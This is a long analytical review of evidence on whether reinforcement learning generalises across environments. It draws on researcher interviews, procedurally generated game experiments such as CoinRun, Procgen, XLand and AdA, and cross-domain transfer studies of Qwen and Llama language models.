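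Zhang, Kong and colleagues also rely on more than data, since their full objective covers the agent's method of updating itself as well as its policy. It scores the agent after the agent has had some time to adapt to each environment. They want the agent to learn, through practice, to work out unfamiliar rules, much as GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples. This makes their position more plausible, but it also means an agent with a poor updating method might gain little from more environments.

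This position paper argues for the approach but does not test it. It makes the fairly modest final claim that an agent needs practice with changing rules if it must cope with new ones. It largely accepts critics' point that an agent that will only work with one set of rules may get most of what it needs from more tasks in that setting. It also accepts that careful human design is often the quickest way to a good environment.

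### Who chooses the environments

Ilya Sutskever's suggestion that companies design environments with tests in mind fits this view. He told Patel that in pretraining nobody had to think hard about which data to use, because they used all of it. The text included much of what people do and think. In reinforcement learning, someone has to choose every environment. He had heard that all the companies have teams that produce new environments and add them to the training mix. He thinks these teams take ideas from the published tests without meaning to.

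If he is right, this would help explain why models score well on tests and then disappoint people who use them for ordinary work, since the tests resemble the training tasks more closely than the work does. It would also be a problem for the proposed remedy, because several thousand environments built to improve scores on the same few dozen tests could be much less varied than one would expect from their number. Web text had less of this problem because the people who wrote it were not trying to improve anyone's test results.

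Patel raised a similar worry with Amodei, asking why companies spend so much on environments that teach models to use Slack, an office messaging service, if models are about to become good at learning on the job. Amodei, speaking only for Anthropic, said that the company wants a lot of data so that the model will generalise. It does not build environments to cover particular skills, he said, just as nobody chose pretraining documents to teach particular sentences. His example was an early language model that received a list of house sizes and prices and continued the pattern, in effect doing a simple regression that it had never seen in that form. He also said that training on tasks with checkable answers already substantially improves performance on tasks without them, though he gave no figures.

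### The comparison with people

Sutskever's other point is much harder to explain by a lack of varied data. He told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he regards as the fundamental problem. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solving every available problem and memorising every technique, with one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because companies collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

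The first student has done nothing but competitive programming, so the comparison could still be an argument for variety. But the second student did not get better judgement from thousands of other training courses. When Patel asked what that student had done before the 100 hours, Sutskever answered only that some people have an "it" factor. Patel suggested that pretraining might be less like this factor and more like the first student's 10,000 hours of practice, except that the model gets the practice without separate training because it is already somewhere in the text. Sutskever doubted that pretraining has a human counterpart. He said that by the age of 15, a person has come across a tiny fraction of the data that a language model gets, and knows much less, but already avoids mistakes that the models make.

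Sutskever accepts that evolution gives people a great deal of help with vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. He doesn't think it explains how people learn mathematics and programming, which are far too recent. If people learn these quickly and reliably too, he argues, they probably have a better general way of learning, not just useful built-in knowledge. He said he has ideas about what that way of learning might be but would not discuss them, and he runs a company that is betting on new methods. He also allowed that human neurons might do more computing than researchers assume, which would make the human ability harder to copy.

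Amodei agrees it is puzzling that models need trillions of words when people don't, but he told Patel that this probably doesn't matter. A language model starts from random numbers, while a human brain starts with a lot of structure. Pretraining and reinforcement learning may therefore correspond to something between evolution and an individual's learning. The fairest comparison with a person's quick learning may be how a trained model uses new information in its prompt. This answers part of Sutskever's argument, but it doesn't explain why people also quickly learn skills that evolution could not have prepared them for.

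Even if Sutskever is right about people, today's methods might still generalise well when trained on more varied data. People are evidence that a better way of learning exists, but Barnett and colleagues need only show that the present way is good enough when the data are broad. An inefficient learner with vastly more experience might still acquire general skills. Sutskever doubts that using a hundred times as much of everything would transform what models can do, although he offered this as a judgement, not an experimental result.

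### Whether anything in the methods favours good generalisation

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, went further in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), saying that researchers are "not seeing transfer anywhere". Gradient descent finds a solution to the problems in the training data, but he thinks nothing in the algorithm favours solutions that also work on new problems. In his view, when a model does generalise well, it is because researchers kept trying different designs until one worked.

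Patel objected that language models had progressed from simple sums to Olympiad problems, which call for many different techniques. He added that coding models had become better at choosing designs that engineers like, even though many designs would work. Sutton replied that nobody knows exactly what data such models were trained on, so they are poor evidence. He also said that if only one solution gets every training problem right, finding it does not count as generalising. He reserves the word for cases in which a learner could have picked a better or a worse solution and picked the better one.

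That distinction matters less to someone who wants a model that works, and supporters of varied data have a good reply to it. In the problem that Song and colleagues solved by hand, training on enough levels left only one perfect policy, the one that ignored the misleading background. The algorithm did not have to favour the better solution because the data had ruled out the others. Sutton would not call this generalisation, but the policy would work on new levels. Barnett and colleagues are in effect hoping that thousands of environments can do the same for much more complicated tasks, where nobody can count the remaining bad solutions.

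Sutton's claim that nothing in the methods favours good solutions is also too strong. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the design of the network influenced which solution training found on the same data. Networks and algorithms are therefore biased towards some solutions, and some of these biases help models generalise. But nobody designed them for this purpose, and it is hard to predict which will help.

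Sutton raised another difficulty that more environments may not solve. According to what he calls the big world hypothesis, the world is far too large for anyone to prepare a learner for all of it in advance. A new employee becomes useful by learning about particular clients, colleagues and habits that no training course could have included. Sutton therefore wants agents that keep learning from everything that happens to them, with no separate training phase. He also told Patel that training a network on something new often damages its existing abilities. That may be manageable when a developer mixes all the environments together, but it is a serious problem for an agent that meets them one after another.

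### Paying for training once

Supporters of the data-diversity explanation answer most complaints about inefficiency with an argument that Patel sets out in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). He describes the laboratories' main research bet, which is that models trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of diverse environments will acquire general problem-solving skills, such as making progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. A model with those skills would more or less be artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of what people can.

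In this view, it hardly matters that models learn very slowly in training. Patel estimates that they are about a millionth as efficient as a person, but a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of user sessions. If it spent a billion dollars on environments, that would come to one dollar per session over the first billion sessions. Users care about how quickly the finished model learns during a session, and Patel says more reinforcement learning has clearly been improving that. Supporters respond similarly to Sutton's example of a new employee. If a model could keep six months of experience at a company in its working memory, it might not need to change its weights at all.

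This is a good answer to the objection that training costs too much, but it doesn't address the objection that the skills fail to carry over. If each new field of work needs its own set of environments, the company has to pay for each set and can spread that cost over only the users in that field. The low price per session therefore depends on the generalisation that the argument is meant to establish.

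Patel himself is not convinced. He calls it an open empirical question whether the bet would succeed even if spending on environments rose from billions of dollars to a trillion. Amodei told him that a model may get worse when it has to handle longer texts than it was trained on, and Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks may not prepare a model for long ones. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, because Amodei was talking about the length of text and not about reinforcement learning.

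His stronger objection in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay is that developers can't build training environments for a lot of important work. He argues that a model that learns so slowly needs both a checkable result and thousands of attempts at the same task from the same starting point. Developers can arrange this for a programming task by giving each of a thousand agents an identical copy of the files, but they can't do it for starting a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign, where the result may take months or years to arrive and nobody can go back and try a different move. However many environments the laboratories build, a model will be able to do such work only if the skills it learned elsewhere carry over.

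## Experiments in games and simulated worlds that vary the number of environments

A program can generate millions of video game levels, which makes it easy to add training tasks. Between 2018 and 2023, several groups used such levels to test the data-diversity explanation, changing the number of training levels while keeping the algorithm fixed. As in the other experiments with games, the agents were small networks that learned from scratch.

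### More levels of the same game

OpenAI's CoinRun agents each made roughly 2 million attempts. An agent with 100 training levels played each one about 20,000 times, while an agent with unlimited levels never saw the same one twice. OpenAI tested a simple network and a deeper one, and trained five agents for each combination of network and training set. In the table, a score of 100 would mean the agent always reached the coin.

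| Training levels | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks had a generalisation gap of about 33 points. The deeper network needed 4,000 levels to reduce the gap to 2 points, and the simple one needed 16,000. The simple network's gap shrank by 31 points between 100 and 16,000 levels, but 10 of those points came from worse play on the training levels, which makes its progress look somewhat greater than it was.

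Training variety and network design could partly substitute for each other. After training on 2,000 levels, the deeper network did about as well on new levels as the simple one did after training on an unlimited number. With only 100 training levels, the deeper network did no better than the simple one.

The number of levels an agent needs also depends on the game. In an OpenAI maze game where the agent could see only the cells around it, the gap was still 12 points with 16,000 training mazes and fell to 1 point only at 64,000.

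In a harder version of CoinRun, with several coins scattered over larger levels, agents trained on 6,400 levels scored 11.7 on those levels and 11.4 on new ones. More training levels still helped even though this gap was small. With an unlimited supply, the score on new levels reached 15.9, so a small gap doesn't show that agents have had enough levels to train on.

Scores on the training levels rose too, from 10.4 with 1,600 levels to 16.0 with an unlimited supply, although agents with more levels had less practice on each. In supervised learning, a larger training set usually lowers the training score. OpenAI attributes the rise to a natural curriculum formed by a large set of levels, in which skills an agent learns on some levels help it on others. The agents had not finished learning when training stopped at 2 billion steps, so those with more levels may have scored higher partly because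 they learned faster.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, found much the same across the 16 games of Procgen. For each game, they trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, the agents strongly overfitted small sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, training scores also rose with the number of levels beyond a certain set size. Larger networks again did better on new levels after training on the same 500 levels.

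Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, roughly as researchers had done with Atari games. An agent moved on when it completed a level and went back to the first one when it failed. Agents rarely got past the twentieth level, but they became competent at the early ones and seemed to be learning the game. Tests on randomly chosen levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

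Variety can also help an agent find a reward in the first place. In eight of the games, Cobbe and colleagues trained an agent on a single hard level. After 200 million steps the average score was zero in all eight, because an agent acting at random hardly ever reaches a reward on such a level. A large set of levels probably includes some that are easy enough for a beginner to complete by luck. More varied data therefore made up for poor exploration, which is a problem with the algorithm.

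Recorded attempts can serve the same purpose. Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, had agents imitate such recordings before or during reinforcement learning. They worked partly in MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds where the only reward comes at the end. As few as two recordings could make the difference between an agent learning an optimal policy and learning nothing. In two Procgen games, recordings from a wider range of levels helped more than recordings of better play.

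### Overfitting to the level generator

In CoinRun and Procgen, the same generator produced both the training and test levels. An agent that scores as well on the test levels as on the training levels has learned to play the kinds of level this generator makes, which may not include the kinds a person would design.

Justesen and colleagues trained agents on generated levels of four games, then tested them on new generated levels and on five hand-made levels per game. One of these agents was the *Frogger* agent that won 57% of new generated levels and no hand-made ones. The table shows their scores converted to percentages of the maximum, using whichever training method did better on the hardest generated levels.

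| Game | New generated levels, hardest setting | Five hand-made levels |
|---|---|---|
| Solarfox (collect gems, dodge bullets) | 63% | 45% to 76% |
| Zelda | 66% | 11% to 47% |
| Boulderdash (dig for gems, dodge boulders) | 28% | 10% to 20% |
| Frogger | 57% | 0% |

In *Solarfox*, the agent played the hand-made levels about as well as the generated ones, although this result comes from a single training run. In the other three games, it did worse on the hand-made levels. Justesen and colleagues estimate that the generators could produce around 10²⁴ levels at the hardest settings, but some features never appeared in them, such as a river in the starting row of *Frogger*.

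It is also hard to tell in advance what a generator leaves out. Justesen and colleagues generated 1,000 levels of each game, reduced every layout to two numbers and looked for clusters. In Boulderdash, all five hand-made levels lay far from the generated ones, which fits the drop in scores. In Zelda, the hand-made levels fell inside the same cluster as the generated ones, but the agent still did much worse on the hand-made levels. This suggests that a level can resemble the generated ones on this measure and still require something the agent never learned.

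The order of the levels mattered too. The *Frogger* agent that won 57% of the generated levels had started on easy ones, and the difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.01 after every win and fell by 0.01 after every loss. Agents that trained only on the hardest levels from the same generator won none. In *Boulderdash*, however, agents that trained with the gradual method never got past a difficulty of about 0.2, and agents did better when they trained on the hardest levels from the start.

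### XLand: new goals and opponents

The AI laboratory DeepMind also varied what the agent had to do. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents in XLand, a three-dimensional world of ramps, platforms and movable objects. Each task combines a landscape, a goal for each player, and the policies of the other players. Each goal combines simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. If players can meet their goals in any of three ways, each requiring three conditions, there are more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

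The agent trained on about 700,000 games. It was then tested on 1,678 combinations of landscape and game that it had not met in training, each with seven different co-players, making 11,746 tasks. It was also tested on 42 hand-made tasks, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

The final agent earned some reward on 95% of the test tasks. The researchers examined the failures and concluded that a person could not have solved those tasks either. Some, for instance, required the agent to make an opponent hold an object. But the agent could earn some reward by meeting its goal for just one of the 900 steps in an attempt, so its result on the hand-made tasks is a better measure of skill. On those tasks, it met its goal for an average of 585 steps, which is at least 65% of the best possible score.

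Some of these tasks resembled the training games. The agent had never trained on hide-and-seek, for example, but many of its training games required it to keep another player in view. In a more unusual test, the agent had to reach an upper floor in a world without ramps, something the training generator never produced. It threw objects about until a slab happened to land against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and climbed up. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the throwing may just have been a habit of moving objects around when nothing else worked.

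XLand is strong evidence that one agent can handle a wide range of new goals. It is weaker evidence that the number of training games was responsible, because the main experiments did not compare agents trained on many games with agents trained on few. Stooke and colleagues instead removed parts of the method and found that variety alone was not enough. Agents trained on tasks drawn at random from XLand's full range, without the special methods for early training, learned nothing useful.

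The most important addition was a filter that chose the training tasks. Before using a task, the system tried it ten times with the current agent and ten times with a random policy. It kept the task only if the agent reliably beat the random policy and still had room to improve. Removing the filter lowered the score on the agent's weaker test games by about 65%. Removing a procedure that copied the best agents in a group and varied their settings lowered it by about 20%, and then using a simpler network lowered it by roughly another 30%.

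The filter selected tasks the current agent could learn from, without widening the range of possible tasks. These results therefore count against the idea that a developer can simply add environments without changing the rest of the training method.

### AdA: new rules

XLand mainly adds tasks, by the distinction that Zhang, Kong and colleagues draw, because the controls and physics never change. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes AdA ("adaptive agent"), a DeepMind agent trained in a successor to XLand that also varies the rules. For example, two objects might vanish when they touch and a third might appear in their place. Each task has its own set of such rules, some of which may be hidden from the agent. There are more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

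An agent can't know a hidden rule in advance, so AdA got several tries at each task and kept its memory between them. During training it had one to six tries. In the tests its weights stayed fixed, so any improvement from one try to the next had to come from what it remembered. AdA is therefore a test of whether varied practice can teach an agent to work out unfamiliar rules, as Zhang, Kong and colleagues hope.

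AdA improved with extra tries on more than 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks from the generator used to train it. On 30 hand-made tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players did, although the players complained of lag. One exception was a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, which people could solve but AdA couldn't. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, where AdA was trained.

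Bauer and colleagues trained agents on either a pool of 200 million tasks or one of 25 billion. Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on new tasks, especially on the tasks they found hardest. The larger of two networks gained more from the larger pool, and Bauer and colleagues suggest that large networks are especially prone to overfitting when the pool is small.

Each pool's size is its number of landscapes multiplied by its number of games. The smaller pool combined 4,000 landscapes with 50,000 games, and the larger one combined 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 games. The larger pool therefore had 125 times as many tasks but only about ten times as many landscapes and games. No agent could have played most of the larger pool's tasks. The main agent trained for 100 billion steps, and a try lasts at least 75 steps, so it had time for at most 1.3 billion tries.

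The larger pool probably helped because its parts were more varied, not because the agent got through more whole tasks. In a run as long as the main one, an agent with 4,000 landscapes would return to each more than 10,000 times on average. The comparison has only two pool sizes and one training run per agent, though Bauer and colleagues say that results differed little between runs.

Simple training tasks can limit learning, as can a lack of variety. Bauer and colleagues also compared two equally large sets of tasks, one less complex than the other, and found that larger networks helped less with the simpler set. However, they tested each agent on tasks like those it had trained on, so the comparison doesn't show how well either agent would have done on the other's tasks.

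Several parts of AdA's success had nothing to do with the variety of its tasks:

| What the researchers changed | Effect on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Type of memory | An agent with a standard recurrent network failed to adapt. One that could look back at stored moments did much better. |
| Length of memory | Longer memory raised scores, most of all on the hardest tasks. |
| Size of the network | Larger networks scored higher, especially with more tries. |
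| Choice of training tasks | Picking tasks at the edge of the agent's ability worked far better than drawing them at random. |
| Early guidance from a smaller trained agent | Without it, a network of 265 million parameters did worse than one of 23 million. |

Training the large network without guidance would alone have suggested, wrongly, that size was harmful. With guidance from the smaller agent early in training, the large network clearly performed better than the small one. Guidance helped even when the teacher and the pupil were the same size and the total amount of experience was equal. Bauer and colleagues suspect that an agent picks up bad internal representations early in training and that a fresh start with a teacher avoids them. If so, the fault is in the learning process, and more tasks might not repair it.

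Bauer and colleagues used different settings in each experiment and warn against comparing them, so the results can't be used to rank these factors. A wide range of tasks helped, but the same range produced much worse agents when the agents had a poor memory or the tasks were chosen at random.

### From game agents to language models

Procgen's figure of 10,000 levels can't be used to estimate how many environments a language model needs. Cobbe and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game, so they measured generalisation to new tasks in the same environment. An agent that had mastered 15 of the games might still have played the sixteenth badly. The XLand and AdA experiments varied far more, but their agents always saw the world through the same camera and used the same controls. A language-model agent that moves from a web shop to a calendar has to handle different commands and information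 presented in a different way.

The game agents with small training sets also repeated each task far more often than R1-Zero did, so they had much more opportunity to memorise individual tasks. A CoinRun agent trained on 100 levels made about 20,000 attempts per level, while R1-Zero, by DeepSeek's figures, made only about 26 per question. If a model like R1-Zero overfits, it may well overfit to the kind of question it practises on, as the *Frogger* agents overfitted to their generator. More questions of the same kind would then help little.

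Differences in starting knowledge make the comparison even harder. A network with random weights has to learn what a wall or an enemy looks like from the training levels themselves, and a hundred levels may not be enough for that. A language model has already been trained on text about shops, calendars and train tickets, so it might need far fewer environments to learn a general strategy. It might also gain less from each extra environment, because it has already learned much of what the environments have in common. The results from games don't show which of these effects to expect.

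These experiments also don't measure whether training damages skills a model already had, because a game agent that starts from random weights has no earlier skills to lose. This kind of damage matters for language models. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model of Xi and colleagues got worse at WebShop after training in BabyAI.

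## How far language models carry over what they learn in one domain

Training a language model in a new environment can improve or damage skills it already has, and Xi and colleagues measured both effects. They used two of Alibaba's openly released Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained copies of each model with GRPO, each in one of five environments, then tested every copy in all five.

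### Training in one environment and testing in five

Besides WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI, they used SearchQA, where an agent answers questions using a search engine, and TextCraft, where it crafts items in a text game based on Minecraft. The environments differ in both content and interface. WebShop needs only two commands, "search" and "click", while ALFWorld has 13, such as "open", "heat" and "slice". The table gives the scores of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, then the change in points after training in each environment.

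| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (untrained score) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

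On average, the larger model gained 41.5 points in the environment where it had trained and 3.4 points in the held-out environments, a transfer ratio of 0.08. The smaller model gained 50.7 and 3.3 points, a ratio of 0.07. More than 60% of the larger model's held-out gain came from BabyAI, where scores rose whatever the model had trained on. In the other four environments, its average held-out gain was 1.7 points.

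Transfer was strongest from SearchQA to WebShop. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole shopping instruction into the search bar and then struggled to work through the results. After training on SearchQA, it searched for the key details and was better at picking information out of a long page. Training on WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2.1 points.

The worst result was the collapse in WebShop performance after training in BabyAI, possibly because of BabyAI's action list. In the smaller model, the same pair produced the largest held-out gain, 13.1 points. Six of the 20 pairs switched between a gain and a loss across the two model sizes, so the averages, which hardly differ, are probably more reliable than any single pair.

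Within a single environment, the same models generalised well from easy tasks to hard ones. Xi and colleagues split each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved them. Training that model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Across the five environments, training on easy tasks raised scores by an average of 40 points on hard test tasks and 34 on easy ones, although the hard tasks had more room for improvement.

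Only the difficulty changed here. The pages, commands and scoring stayed the same. Much of what the model learned was probably how to operate the environment. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, for example, the smaller model's average fell from 10.8 turns per task to 4.2. Knowing how the shop's pages work helps with any purchase, easy or hard, but not with heating an apple in ALFWorld.

It is less clear why training elsewhere improves performance more in some environments than in others. Xi and colleagues suggest that performance in SearchQA and ALFWorld improves little because these environments reject imprecise actions and give sparse feedback. ALFWorld, for instance, returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command. But TextCraft is also strict and rewards only complete success, and both models improved there after training in any of the other environments.

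### Adding a second environment

Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in one environment and then in another, using all 20 ordered pairs. Adding the second environment barely improved transfer. The model's average gain in the remaining three environments was 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 after training in one. This is only weak evidence against the data-diversity explanation, because two environments are still very few, and training in them one after the other may work less well than mixing them.

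The order of training sometimes mattered more than the second environment. A model trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 in TextCraft, but one trained in the reverse order scored 25.0, below the untrained model's 33.6. Xi and colleagues think the first order worked better because it went from an environment with detailed feedback to a stricter one.

The model lost little of what it had learned in the first environment when it was trained in a second. Scores in the first environment fell by an average of 2 points, and the largest drop was from 80.9 to 71.6 in TextCraft after training in SearchQA. These results should ease Sutton's worry about forgetting, at least for two environments.

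But training in the first environment didn't help the model in the second either. Its final score there was on average 2.3 points lower than if it had trained there from the beginning, and it was higher in only five of the 20 cases. Xi and colleagues say that training in sequence generally matches or beats direct training, which seems to overstate their results.

They also trained a model on a mixture of all five environments, and training on the five one after another gave comparable results. One model can therefore learn several environments at once. But they held out no environment, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on the mixture would have helped the model in a new one.

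### New questions of a familiar kind

For models that answer a question in a single turn, the usual test of generalisation is a set of questions that the developer kept out of training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, examined how much such a test can reveal. They trained one model with GRPO on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions, then gave both models the test questions. If P_train and P_test are the two scores, the Oracle Performance Gap is

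(P_test − P_train) / P_test.

For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, there was almost no gap, even though the second model had trained on the exact questions in the test.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| DeepScaler (competition mathematics) | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% |
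| HeadQA (Spanish medical exams) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

The gap stayed between −0.8% and 1.1% across these benchmarks and two model sizes, and it was also small with another algorithm and with a Llama model. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions, the gap ranged from about 5% to 36%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the training and test questions are so similar that separating them is no longer very informative. The result may also be partly due to how little the models trained on each question. The models generated five answers per question in each of five passes through the data, or about 25 attempts, far fewer than game agents with small training sets made at each level. Even the model trained on the MATH test questions got a quarter of them wrong, so it had not memorised the answers. The generalisation gap, which was so large in games, can therefore be close to zero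 in a language model even when the model's new skill does not transfer far.

To test how far learning carries over, Chen and colleagues trained models on 2,000 very similar problems. They used text embeddings to sort the rest of a collection of about 45,000 mathematics problems by how much their content differed from the training set. In the most similar fifth, the larger model scored 7.25 points higher than before training. The gain shrank steadily as the problems became less similar, and in the least similar fifth the model scored 2.5 points lower than before. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 2.25 points in the most similar fifth and lost 3.75 in the least similar.

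Each of these tests had only 80 problems, so 2.5 points equals two problems and the losses at the far end could be chance. The downward trend is more convincing because it appeared in both models. All the problems were mathematics and had the same form of question and answer, so changing the content alone was enough to eliminate the gain.

A third test changed the rules of familiar problems. One problem defined average speed as time divided by distance and asked for the speed of a car that travels 120 km in two hours. The larger model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems but 41.2% on the altered ones, and it often applied the rule it already knew. Chen and colleagues report no score for the untrained model on the altered problems, so this weakness could come entirely from pretraining, where the model learned the usual formula for speed.

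Difficulty also affected training differently in mathematics than in WebShop. On a test with equal numbers of questions at five levels of difficulty, the larger model scored 79.0% both before and after training on the easiest problems. Training on the hardest problems raised the score to 81.5%. An agent new to WebShop can learn how the shop works from easy purchases, but the Qwen models could already recognise and answer mathematics questions, so they had less to learn from easy problems.

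### Which subjects gain from training on others

Transfer between subjects also depends on the subject. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared six: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", in which the model has to work out what a program will do without running it. Using 3,000 examples from each subject, they trained base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters with GRPO, either on one subject or on all six.

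Mathematics, code and science improved after training on almost any subject. The other three improved substantially only when the model trained on them directly, although tables also gained a little from other subjects in the 32-billion-parameter model. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the difference. Qwen2.5's pretraining data included a lot of mathematics, code and science, so the model already has relevant abilities that training on almost any reasoning task can bring out. The data included far fewer logic puzzles, so the model has to learn to solve them by training on them.

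If this is right, an improvement in mathematics after training on code is weak evidence that the model learned a general skill from code. A comparison of repeated attempts supports the same conclusion. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the trained 7-billion-parameter model outperformed its base model with one attempt per problem, but the base model had caught up by 64 attempts. On zebra puzzles, logic puzzles that involve working out who owns what from a list of clues, the trained model solved puzzles that the base model still missed after many attempts.

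However, Cheng and colleagues inferred how much of each subject Qwen had seen rather than measuring it. Difficulty could also explain the results. Scores on harder tests improved less from training on other subjects, even within mathematics and code, and several of the logic and simulation tests were among the hardest. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to pretrain otherwise identical models with more or fewer logic puzzles, which would be expensive.

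Training on all six subjects together worked about as well for each subject as training on it alone, and sometimes better. Cheng and colleagues then trained larger runs on 92,000 examples from the six subjects. They compared the result with three models that other groups had trained from the same base model on narrower data, two on mathematics and one on science and related subjects. These are the scores at 7 billion parameters:

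| Test | Trained on six subjects | Three narrower models |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 77.3 | 70.4 to 87.0 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 82.6 | 58.1 to 67.4 |
| Tables (HiTab) | 74.2 | 50.4 to 54.4 |
| Zebra puzzles | 39.4 | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval), not in training | 35.8 | 32.7 to 39.6 |
| Mixed language and reasoning tasks (LiveBench), not in training | 18.6 | 12.6 to 19.8 |

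The broader training data greatly improved results on tables and zebra puzzles, which were in that data. On the two tests from outside the six subjects, the model did no better than the best of the narrower models. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 5.5 points higher than the best narrower model on LiveBench but about the same on the instruction-following test. Six subjects may be too few to produce general ability, or a model may need to be large to benefit from them. The groups also used different training settings, so the data doesn't explain every difference in the table.

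Even within one subject, the choice of training problems affected transfer. Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller model once on all their mathematics problems and once mainly on the harder ones. The harder set raised its score on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered its score on HumanEval, a set of fairly simple programming tasks, from 82.3% to 73.1%. Performance on those programming tasks dropped sharply after about 100 steps of training on the harder set.

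### Whether the learning algorithm is to blame

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, attribute poor transfer to reinforcement learning itself. They compared 18 published models with the models they were trained from, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which covers medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. On average, reinforcement learning raised scores by 2.9 points in the domains used in training and lowered them by 3.2 points in the others.

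Those averages include eight models, out of 18, that did worse than their starting models even in the domains they had trained on. Hu and colleagues emphasise a 7-billion-parameter coding model called Absolute Zero Reasoner, which gained 30 points in code and lost 23 elsewhere. Its developers used almost no training data, so Hu and colleagues argue that the failure comes from the algorithm and not from overfitting to a large dataset.

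This case is unconvincing. The model trained by self-play on tasks it generated itself, so its experience could be narrow even without a dataset. Its starting model also scored only 0.5% on a set of basic programming tasks where a smaller model from the same family scored 67%. The starting model probably wasn't writing its answers in a form the grader accepted. If so, part of the 30-point gain came from learning the format. The 14-billion-parameter version of the same system gained 25 points in code and 24 points elsewhere.

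The second half of *Breaking Barriers* is better controlled. Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, each on 40,000 examples from a different domain. None improved significantly across the domains it hadn't trained on. Training on mathematics or code made the model worse at knowledge questions, though training on mathematics helped with code. Training on knowledge questions helped with mathematics but lowered scores on the knowledge benchmarks, even though reward on the training questions rose by 71%. Medicine, law and finance may be too different to count as a single "knowledge" domain.

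Hu and colleagues propose that gains carry over when two domains need similar reasoning. They had one language model solve problems from all three domains and another label each step of the solutions, for example as planning or checking. Judged by these labels, mathematics and code were the most alike, and code and knowledge questions the least. But the distance between two domains is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why training on knowledge questions helped with mathematics when training on mathematics didn't help with knowledge questions.

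To support their claim about the algorithm, they repeated the mathematics run with DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, and with a different starting model:

| Starting model and algorithm | Change in mathematics | Change in the other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-based, 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | +3.1 | −1.8 |
| The same model, DAPO | +4.0 | −1.3 |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters, GRPO | +6.5 | +1.4 |

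Hu and colleagues stress that the two columns differ by about 5 points in every row, and conclude that weak generalisation is inherent in the process. But reinforcement learning slightly reduced the Qwen-based model's performance in other domains and slightly improved the Llama model's (a transfer ratio of about 0.2), so the starting model mattered. DAPO and GRPO are also so similar that their agreement is weak evidence about reinforcement learning algorithms in general.

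More importantly, all three runs trained only on mathematics. If narrow data is the cause, that training would not teach a model anything that helps with law, whichever algorithm was used, whereas if the algorithm is the cause, the model would have failed on law even after much broader training. Both explanations therefore predict what Hu and colleagues found. They also predict the low transfer ratios that Xi and colleagues, who used GRPO in every run, found for agents. Training on a single domain can show how large the problem is, but not which explanation is right.

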